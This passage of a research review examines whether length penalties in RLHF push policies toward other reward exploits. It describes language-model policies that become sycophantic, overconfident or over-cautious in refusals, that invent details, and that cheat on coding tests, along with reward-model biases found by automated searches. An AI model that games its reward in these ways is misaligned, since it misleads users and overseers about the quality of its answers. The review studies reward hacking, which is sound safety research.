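| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

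The strong penalty made answers 17% shorter than they were with no penalty. The policy also got many more trivia questions wrong and stated slightly higher confidence. Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their starting levels, so RLHF by itself didn't cause the change. Lamparth and colleagues measure true quality by trivia accuracy and treat stated confidence as a spurious feature, so the result is harmful substitution under their classification.

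### Accuracy changed much more than confidence

The strongly penalised policies were more overconfident, mainly because they were wrong more often. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that increase and higher confidence for 4. The reward model's preference for confident answers does not easily explain why confidence rose so little or why accuracy on trivia fell so much.

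The four runs with the strong penalty probably also differed a lot from one another. The interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, but a test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of only about 3 points either way, so most of that width must come from differences between seeds. One or two runs may have deteriorated badly while the others changed little.

MMLU accuracy held steady, perhaps because the test only asks for a letter. A policy can recognise the right answer among four options but fail to produce it without them. The policy may also have started refusing to answer. Lamparth and colleagues didn't count refusals in these tests, though they think an increase unlikely. They point out that no rescaling of the confidence numbers could undo the drops in accuracy and AUROC, and that the judge had the correct answers. But a judge with the correct answers would still mark a refusal wrong.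 Reading a few hundred of the trivia answers would probably show whether refusals explain the lower accuracy.

There is also no measure of how good the policies' ordinary answers were. The training prompts were general instructions, and a comparison of answers to such prompts might have favoured either the shorter or the longer ones.

The sycophancy results show no trend. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model gave in so often that there was little room for an increase. That seems to be only a partial explanation, since the starting rate of 65% is well below 100%.

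### There was little length exploitation to remove

Without a penalty, training lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, or 6%, whereas answers more than doubled in length in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment. The 256-token limit partly explains the difference, because it stopped the policy from learning to write very long answers. This reward model also only mildly favours longer answers to the same prompt. Training was brief too. The batch settings imply one prompt per step, which means about 600 prompts and 2,400 answers in the whole run.

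The middle penalty reduced the average length to 188 tokens, close to the starting model's 192, which is roughly what a length control should do. No other measure clearly changed. However, the estimated changes in accuracy and confidence were in the same direction as under the strong penalty, and Lamparth and colleagues reasonably note that four seeds may be too few to detect a moderate effect.

Accuracy clearly fell only at 170 tokens, 11% below the model's starting length. By then, the penalty more than cancelled a reward for length and actively rewarded brevity, so the loss of accuracy could be due to overcorrection.

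The strong penalty, 0.08 per token, was four times β. Under the optimal policy, each extra token therefore divides an answer's odds by exp(0.08/0.02), or about 55, unless a higher reward-model score makes up for it. The runs evidently stopped far from that optimum, and longer training might have shortened the answers much further.

Lamparth and colleagues propose a useful check, applying only a fraction of the correction to see whether quality improves. If a weaker version helps, the original was too strong, but if no version helps, the correction is removing something valuable at any strength. Their two penalties are a coarse version of this check, and neither raised trivia accuracy. Penalties of 1 or 2 would be more informative, especially in a run where the unpenalised policy had become much wordier than its starting model.

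### The missing run

Optimisation could have moved from length to confidence only if the reward model rewarded confidence. That is plausible, since it was among the models that lowered scores most for hedging in Fein and colleagues' tests. Yet training without the length penalty left stated confidence at 80%, about where it began.

One explanation that fits the results is that longer answers contain more caveats, so rewarding length kept confidence down. Removing that reward would then let confidence rise, as in the previous section's example of two negatively correlated features.

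These results fit a simpler explanation just as well, which is that shortening an answer removes some of its caveats. Lamparth and colleagues themselves write that a length penalty removes hedging. A policy that has learned to leave out caveats might state higher probabilities even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores, because a length control can shift features that the scores don't depend on.

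The training prompts also make it less likely that the reward model directly rewarded stated confidence. Ordinary instructions rarely ask for a probability, so the reward model would rarely have had a high one to reward. The rise on TriviaQA presumably carried over from some other change in how the policy wrote.

A length penalty *without* the reward model would help to decide between these explanations. The experiment has three of the four combinations it needs:

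| | No reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 56% accuracy, 81% confidence (starting model) | 56% accuracy, 80% confidence |
| Strong length penalty | Not run | 41% accuracy, 84% confidence |

The missing run would use −λ × tokens/100 as its entire reward, with the same KL penalty. Training should stop when the answers average 170 tokens, because without a reward model to counteract the penalty they would probably keep shrinking. If accuracy fell and confidence rose by as much as before, shortening alone would explain the result. If both barely changed, the reward model must have contributed, and the substitution explanation would be much more convincing.

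Standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their spread, so a large length penalty makes the reward model's own preferences count for less. That alone can't explain the drop in accuracy, because the starting model scored 56% without any training on those preferences.

Lamparth and colleagues also suggest comparing answers to the same prompt to check whether the reward model gives higher scores to the more confident ones after adjusting for length. They expect that it would, and say this would confirm their classification. That result would show that a reward for confidence was available, but not that the policy became more confident because of it.

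Earlier work found signs that RLHF makes models more assertive, but the unpenalised runs show no such effect here. Other work found that RLHF distorts the probabilities a model assigns to multiple-choice answers and that a single rescaling largely corrects this, but rescaling can't undo the changes here.

They also cite an independent audit of the same reward model, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026). It rewrote answers without changing their length and found that the reward model favoured ten of 17 candidate features that a strong language-model judge disfavoured. These included triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official, and made-up supporting details. A policy under a length penalty therefore has other exploits available, and invented details would reduce factual accuracy. However, the audit didn't test confidence, and the paper cautions that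 a policy may never learn to exploit a bias in its reward model. Nobody has checked whether the penalised policies invented more details than the unpenalised ones.

These replies make it hard to blame RLHF in general. They don't separate the effect of shorter answers from an effect of the reward model.

### The same control with a different starting model

The experiment used one starting model, one reward model and one set of prompts. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the choice of starting model alone can change the outcome.

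Their proof uses a reward that adds up length, another spurious feature and true quality, with equal weights. The control removes length. By the covariance formula, this raises quality if length and quality are negatively correlated in the starting model's answers, and lowers it if they are positively correlated. The other spurious feature stays put if it is uncorrelated with length and moves otherwise. With suitable correlations, the same edit to the same reward model produces success, success with side effects, harmful substitution or overcorrection. (In their example of harmful substitution, the other spurious feature becomes *less* common, so the proof doesn't show that exploits grow.)

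A test that scores a fixed set of answers gives the same result in all four cases, even if the true quality of every answer is known, because neither the reward model nor the answers have changed. A developer has to examine what the policy writes after training, or at least what best-of-N selects. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with two or more unrelated starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

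### Refusals under a length penalty

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also tested a length penalty in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. They trained their reward models on the HH dialogues and used GPT-4 to compare each policy with its supervised starting model repeatedly during PPO training. Ordinary PPO policies became much worse late in training. A length penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still declined towards the end. Miao and colleagues attribute this late decline to habits that length doesn't capture, such as excessive caution, and give examples that Lamparth and colleagues describe as over-cautious refusals. A KL penalty prevented the decline but also limited the improvement.

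This shows that exploitation can continue under a length penalty. It doesn't show that refusals increased, because Miao and colleagues didn't count them in the policies trained without the penalty. They list excessive caution among the common faults of RLHF models, so the refusals may have occurred without the penalty too. An increase is still plausible, because a refusal often takes only a sentence or two, and a per-token penalty reduces its reward less than a full answer's. As with confidence, the penalty could have this effect whether or not the reward model favoured refusals.

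Their other comparisons suggest that the length penalty helped overall, although nobody compared the length-penalised policies with the ordinary PPO ones directly. Miao and colleagues were mainly testing their own method, which penalises unusual changes in the size of the activations as they pass through the model's last layer. They compared it with the other policies using four language models and four test sets. In all 16 combinations, GPT-4 chose the new method's answer less often against the length-penalised policy than against the ordinary PPO policy. With Llama 3 8B, for instance, the new method won 68% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on general instructions and 58% with the length-penalised version. On prompts designed to test harmlessness, the figures were 78% and 52%.

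*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026) provides the only refusal measurement in Lamparth and colleagues' survey. It trains a reward model to ignore irrelevant features in general. In best-of-N selection, the responses picked by the corrected reward model refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those picked by the original, at every N. The consistent direction is interesting, but the effect is tiny, there are no error bars, and the correction wasn't specific to length.

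### Length and sycophancy can fall together

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that training a policy to use one exploit increased its use of others. If exploits competed, the others should have stayed the same or decreased. They trained one policy, called the Hacker, to find exploits in a fixed reward model. A small network called the Auditor learned to recognise those exploits from the reward model's activations, while the Hacker learned to evade the Auditor.

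As an earlier section mentioned, training on length exploits also increased sycophancy exploits, and vice versa. Training a Hacker to cheat on coding tests also raised its sycophancy rate, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy.

Beigi and colleagues then used the Auditor as a defence. A new policy trained on the reward

r(x,y) × A(x,y)^γ

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine and γ sets how severely a low estimate cuts the reward. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also reduced the others:

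| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy rate | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Coding tests | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

The Auditor trained on length reduced sycophancy almost 90% as much as the one trained on sycophancy, whereas the popular claim predicts that sycophancy would increase.

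However, a per-token penalty may not work the same way. The Auditor learns from answers that score suspiciously high compared with the ones people preferred, so it can detect signs of exploitation unrelated to length. It also reduces the reward only for suspect answers, whereas a length penalty reduces it for every token.

The same paper offers a closer comparison because it used ODIN's two-headed reward model as a baseline. With Llama 3.1 8B, the sycophancy rate was 34.1% before reinforcement learning, 67.6% after ordinary PPO and 48.4% after PPO with ODIN. The drop from ordinary PPO to PPO with ODIN was similar for the other two language models. If ODIN's second head tracked length in these runs, as in the original method, controlling length coincided with a large fall in sycophancy.

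Some of that fall may only mean that the ODIN policy learned less overall. Ordinary PPO raised helpfulness from 44.8 to 79.2, while ODIN raised it only to 67.2, a gain about a third smaller. But sycophancy rose less than half as much with ODIN as with PPO, so weaker training probably isn't the whole explanation.

Lamparth and colleagues saw no clear change in sycophancy, perhaps because their training hadn't increased it. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PPO roughly doubled the sycophancy rate, so there was added sycophancy for a control to remove. The policies in the two studies may also have learned different exploits. A policy that pads its answers and gives in when challenged can reduce both length and sycophancy, while one that saves words by reassuring the user may face a trade-off between them.

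### When shorter answers lose content

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) suggests that pressure towards brevity can lower quality by itself. Wu and colleagues trained policies with PPO on separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. When they gave relevance more weight, answers became shorter and the scores for factuality and completeness fell. They interpret this as competition between the three goals.

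Lamparth and colleagues say this result could be either overcorrection or harmful substitution. All three goals stayed in the reward, and emphasising one lowered the policy's scores on the others. That resembles the loss of trivia accuracy more than the discovery of a new exploit. The scores also came from the reward models used in training, which may not track real factuality.

The other study, *Shorten After You're Right* (2026), concerns models trained to reason step by step. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it found that a length penalty applied throughout training could make the reasoning collapse and performance drop. This kind of training usually rewards correct final answers, so a learned preference for confident wording is an unlikely cause. The policy can avoid the penalty by reasoning less.

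### The comparison with image classifiers

Lamparth and colleagues also draw on *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), a study of image classifiers. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two kinds of car, and in the training photographs each kind usually appears against a different background and next to a different kind of object. The classifier can use the background or the object as a shortcut instead of looking at the car. The study found that correcting for one shortcut made classifiers rely more on another that the researchers hadn't labelled.

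Even so, the correction narrowed the accuracy gap on the hardest images, where neither shortcut pointed to the right answer. So a classifier can rely more on the remaining shortcut and still do better on these images.

Classifiers might also substitute one cue for another more readily than policies do. A classifier that can no longer use the background makes more errors on its training labels, and relying more on the nearby object reduces those errors. A policy trained with a fixed β can instead end training with a lower reward.

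## Whether exploits moved or were only noticed later

Few experiments compare policies trained with and without a length control, so the claim that exploits moved rests mostly on the order of events. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Policies trained on human preferences learned to write longer answers.
2. Researchers and developers then introduced length controls.
3. Afterwards, researchers reported that models overuse lists and bold text, sound too confident and flatter their users.
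4. Policies therefore began to exploit these features, or exploited them more, once length had stopped paying.
5. The length controls caused the change.

The evidence for step 1 is good. Step 2 is true of research papers but less clearly of the models people use. Companies rarely publish their rewards, and the Arena's main ranking still didn't adjust for length when Llama 4 came out in April 2025. Step 3 is true of some features but not of sycophancy, which researchers had measured before most length controls existed.

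The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. A paper's date shows when someone measured a habit, but models may already have had it for years. Even if a habit did grow at the right time, step 5 would still need a reason to attribute the growth to length controls rather than to the many other things that changed in the same years.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives a similar-sounding account, in which policies first exploit surface features, then fabricate reasoning, then manipulate the evaluator, and finally tamper with tests or tools. One reason Wang and colleagues give is that earning a high score in an evaluator's blind spots takes less computation. But they put verbosity, sycophancy and formatting together in the first stage, so their account doesn't have flattery following length. In their account, policies move between stages because of greater capability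 and stronger optimisation, not because an earlier exploit was controlled. They offer this as a hypothesis to organise the literature and haven't tested it in a training run.

### Exploits that came before the controls

Perez and colleagues had measured sycophancy by 2022, and Sharma and colleagues then studied the free-form answers of five assistants, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Most of the length controls in this report's earlier sections date from 2023 or later, so sycophancy can't have started as a response to them, though it may have grown because of them.

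Lists also became more common in an experiment without a length control. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether averaging several reward models would stop a policy from exploiting the mistakes of any one of them. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, turned each into a reward model, and trained policies on the individual reward models and on the combined score. On a set of helpful dialogues, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50% under the combined score and under three of the five individual reward models. In the preference data, about 8% of answers were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers.

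Eisenstein and colleagues describe no length control in this training. Their policies began using lists while the reward for longer answers was unchanged. Counting lists in the preference pairs would not have revealed a problem, since raters had chosen them no more often than they had rejected them. Lists may have tended to appear in answers that scored well for some other reason, or the reward models may have extrapolated badly to answers unlike those in their data.

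Averaging didn't help because the reward models shared the mistake. Each had seen different pretraining text, but all had the same architecture and learned from the same preferences. A quirk of one reward model would probably have averaged out. The rise in lists therefore looks like a common result of this kind of training, at least for the small models in the study. (It may not be a typical size of effect, because the researchers picked out the most dramatic changes by hand.)

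The other two tasks complicate the idea that exploits take turns. On Reddit summaries, training with the combined reward roughly doubled both summary length and the amount of text shared with the original post. That looks like two exploits at once, although longer summaries naturally share more text with their source. On news summaries, the reward was for factual consistency, and the policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leave less to get wrong. So a policy can also become vaguer without an added length penalty, though here the reward itself favoured brevity.

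The table lists the main length controls alongside the first measurements of other features that this report has described. The years are publication years, and some of the work circulated earlier.

| Year | Length controls | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues limit summary length and adjust for it | – |
| 2022 | – | Perez and colleagues: sycophancy |
| 2023 | Singhal and colleagues: length penalties, balanced data; *Loose lips sink ships*: a small model that absorbs length | Sharma and colleagues: sycophancy in five assistants; Eisenstein and colleagues: lists in trained policies |
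| 2024 | ODIN, R-DPO, SimPO, length-controlled win rate, style control | Zhang and colleagues: bold text, lists, emojis; Zhou and colleagues: raters' bias against uncertainty |
| 2025 | ALBM, FiMi-RM | Leng and colleagues: stated confidence; Bharadwaj and colleagues: vagueness, jargon |
| 2026 | Fein and colleagues: projection | Fein and colleagues: answer order, resemblance to particular models' writing |

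The dates fit migration best for stated confidence and vagueness, which researchers measured after a burst of work on length. They are not evidence of migration for the last entry, Fein and colleagues' 2026 finding that reward models respond to the order of answers and to how closely an answer resembles a particular language model's style. Fein and colleagues found this because they tested for it, and it would be odd to conclude from the date that policies had only just moved on to these features.

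### Researchers kept looking

Once the largest known bias has a name and several proposed fixes, researchers look for another. This would produce the same sequence of papers even if no model had changed. If the newly named biases were there all along, models trained before anyone controlled length should show them as strongly as newer models do, whereas if exploits moved, the older models should show them less.

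The closest evidence is the older DeBERTa reward model that Fein and colleagues tested. It had the strongest preference for length and favored users' wrong suggestions more often than the four newer reward models did, which fits the first prediction. But it is a reward model, not a policy, and it was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones in the first place.

Automated searches show how much researchers can find when they look for biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) gave a language model answers with their rewards and had it propose features that seemed to raise the reward. Other language models then rewrote answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The search kept features that raised the reward but made answers worse according to a strong judge model, generated variations on them, and repeated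 the process. The researchers ran the search on 20 topics, using the same Skywork-Llama reward model as the GRPO experiment in the previous section.

The search ended with 17 candidates from seven of the topics. The ten mentioned in the previous section held up on prompts that the search hadn't seen. The most peculiar was triple spacing between words, and the way it was found shows how much the search depends on luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the search began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward by 0.40 on average. Next came repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76. Extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces by 0.41. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

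This discovery was made without training a policy, so its date doesn't show that policies had run out of better exploits. No policy was trained for a more worrying result either, in which adding plausible false details about a made-up event raised the reward by 2.52. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to choosing the false version about 93% of the time, but the judge chose it only 16% of the time.

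Other searches have found several features at once. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found six candidate mechanisms for reward hacking in just 50 pairs of answers. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the preference pairs of RewardBench 2 and recovered length thresholds, counts of list items and counts of formatting markers, none of which had been specified in advance. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges and reward models for 12 biases and found that even strong ones were highly susceptible to several. Most of this work concerns fixed answers, so it can't show which features policies exploit. But it suggests that a newly found bias is weak evidence of a new exploit, because reward models have many biases that no one has measured yet.

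New tests can also create an apparent trend, because the same model could look much more sycophantic on a 2026 test than on a 2022 one. Early studies of sycophancy mostly used single questions. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, newer benchmarks measure how quickly a model gives in over several turns of pressure, or how much it validates the image users want to have of themselves. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) varies how elaborate the interaction is, and reports that giving in under pressure lowers accuracy by 6.3 points on average.

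### An unchanged habit can look larger

Removing the reward for length makes the other biases a larger share of the remaining reward. In the worked example from an earlier section, formatting accounted for a fifth of the variation in reward before length was removed and all of it afterwards, but the policy used exactly as much formatting as before at a fixed β. An audit that ranks biases by their share of the reward would now rank formatting first instead of second.

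In one of the comparisons by Shinoda and colleagues, a length penalty reduced the number of bold markers per answer, but the answers shrank proportionally more, so bold text became denser. Someone skimming those answers might well think the model had started using more bold text.

If formatting exploits were only noticed later, the number of lists or bold phrases per answer should stay flat or fall after length is controlled, and only their density or ranking should rise. If the exploits moved, the number itself should rise. Flattery is harder to judge by counting, because a single compliment at the start of an answer stands out more when the answer is short, but a reader may also be right to find it more annoying there.

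### Readers wanted some of it

Some formatting may have spread because people like it. If so, it should have spread mostly on prompts where it helps, people shown the same text with and without formatting should choose the formatted version, and removing the formatting should make them less satisfied. If the policy is exploiting the reward model, formatting should also have spread on prompts where readers don't want it.

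The evidence on lists is mixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that, on short factual questions, people chose lists about as often as reward models did. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that the Skywork-Llama reward model strongly favoured lists when users asked how to do an everyday task, but not on a broad mixture of 512 prompts. Lists suit instructions, so this preference seems fairly appropriate. Because it depends on the prompts, a researcher can find a preference for lists that appears new just by changing them.

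The lists in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues are harder to defend. Raters had shown no overall preference for lists, yet the policy used them in half its answers. Bold text is also a doubtful case, because the Skywork-Llama reward model favoured it on both the broad mixture and the how-to prompts.

### The data and the starting models changed

Developers replaced their preference data and base models several times between 2020 and 2026. If those changes explain the new habits, swapping the data or the base model should change the habits even when the length control stays the same. If exploits moved because length was controlled, switching on the control should change the habits even when everything else is held fixed.

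There is good evidence that training data matters. Fein and colleagues link the newer reward models' dislike of long arithmetic answers to datasets that developers had curated against verbosity. *Patterning in Practice* provides more direct evidence, because it kept the same preference pairs and changed only the weight each pair had in training. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model retrained this way gained 14.2 points on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the worse answer has the richer style, and lost 14.0 on the Easy ones. These pair weights, computed for the 9-billion-parameter model, also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and to some extent in a Llama model, which suggests that much of the bias was in the data.

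As a side effect, the reweighting made accuracy collapse on safety-related prompts that a model should answer. The researchers traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the link by removing them. The correction for style made another behaviour worse through the reward model's training examples, before policy training could produce a new exploit.

A reward model's biases also depend on its base model, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) concludes. The Skywork reward models share a training pipeline but start from different language models. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama accepted users' wrong suggestions somewhat more often than the one built on Qwen.

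For policies, the starting point can matter far more than that. Zhang and colleagues began one set of experiments with a version of Llama 3 that almost never used bold text and another with a version that used it in more than 40% of its answers. A developer who switched from the first to the second while adding a length penalty would see a large rise in bold text even if the penalty had no effect on bolding.

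### Developers picked models that scored well

The last rival explanation is selection by leaderboard. If developers choose among many variants by their scores, released models will drift towards what voters or judges like, regardless of the training reward. This predicts that two versions of one model will differ when the developer tunes one of them for a leaderboard, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. It also predicts that answers will stay long as long as the leaderboard gives credit for length, whereas migration requires the reward for length to be removed first.

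This explanation can overlap with migration, though. A developer who selects variants by a length-controlled win rate is applying a length control by hand, and may end up with the variant that has the most bold text or the warmest tone. The exploit would then have moved because of the developer's choice, without any change in the training reward. In that case, formatting and tone should shift after a leaderboard changes its rule, most of all in models from developers who watch it closely. The Arena's introduction of style control in August 2024 would be a natural place to look, although style control discouraged formatting too.

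More than one of these explanations could be true, and exploits could also have moved. I think sycophancy and lists were present early, while the dates for stated confidence and vagueness fit almost any explanation.

### Why benchmark scores seldom decide

Testing reward models before and after a length control cannot, in general, settle whether exploits moved or were only noticed later. The proof by Lamparth and colleagues in the previous section shows that two reward models can get identical results on a benchmark of fixed answers and still produce quite different policies when used for training.

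Their four cases differ only in how length correlates with a second spurious feature and with true quality in the starting policy's answers. The table shows the results at β = 1 and uses 0.1 for the small positive correlation in the third case.

| Correlation of length with second feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
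| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution (harmful) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the case labelled substitution, the second feature decreases, but changing its correlation with length from 0.5 to −0.5 makes it increase by 0.5, and the benchmark still can't detect it. The theorem therefore also applies to the popular version of the claim.

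The construction is limited in practice because the benchmark's answers come from a different source than the starting policy's. A researcher who samples answers from the starting policy and knows β can reweight them by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. Lamparth and colleagues point this out, and add that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives. Surprising exploits are also most likely in those cases.

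A theorem about what can happen doesn't establish how often it happens, and real benchmarks do carry some information. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on preferences with varying amounts of noise and used other reward models in the set as the standard of quality. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-N answers and 0.61 with that of PPO policies. Correlations of this size are useful for choosing a reward model but much too weak for detecting a modest rise in flattery, which the benchmark wasn't measuring anyway. In a smaller comparison of four reward models by Ivison and colleagues (2024), the one with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest policy, although the policies were within 1.2 points of one another and each came from a single run.

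### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues then checked 30 published methods for correcting reward biases, including many of the length controls in this report. None came with the measurements needed to show that it removed one bias without shifting another or damaging quality.

Five of the methods lowered quality in at least one setting. The evidence for two of them comes from the survey's own re-tests, and one of those two is the projection method that Fein and Lamparth helped develop. Another 12 improved the quality of a trained policy's answers or of answers picked by best-of-N, but their developers reported too few other features to show whether there were side effects. The remaining 13 had no measurement of policy quality.

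This standard is demanding, and the people applying it also devised it. A paper that aims to shorten answers without lowering quality can succeed without measuring flattery. Still, the 30 papers don't show whether exploits moved or stayed put when researchers corrected a bias.

### What a decisive comparison would measure

Researchers have to test this by examining what policies write. The basic design is to train from the same starting model, prompts and reward model, once with the length control and once without, using several seeds each. Researchers would then measure true quality and several other features in both sets of answers. Lamparth and colleagues suggest length, confidence and sycophancy as a minimum. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a broader set for reward models that would also work here: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.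 An automated search could add features that nobody had thought of, but researchers would then need to count them in the trained policies' answers.

The policies with and without the length control should be compared at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Otherwise the policy with the control may show less flattery only because it has learned less overall, or more only because a change in the scale of the rewards let it move further. Developers who add a length control usually leave β unchanged, so a second comparison at equal β would show the effect in practice. If flattery rose at equal KL but not at equal β, the control would have made flattery a more effective way to gain reward from a fixed amount of optimisation, without making the developer's own model more flattering.
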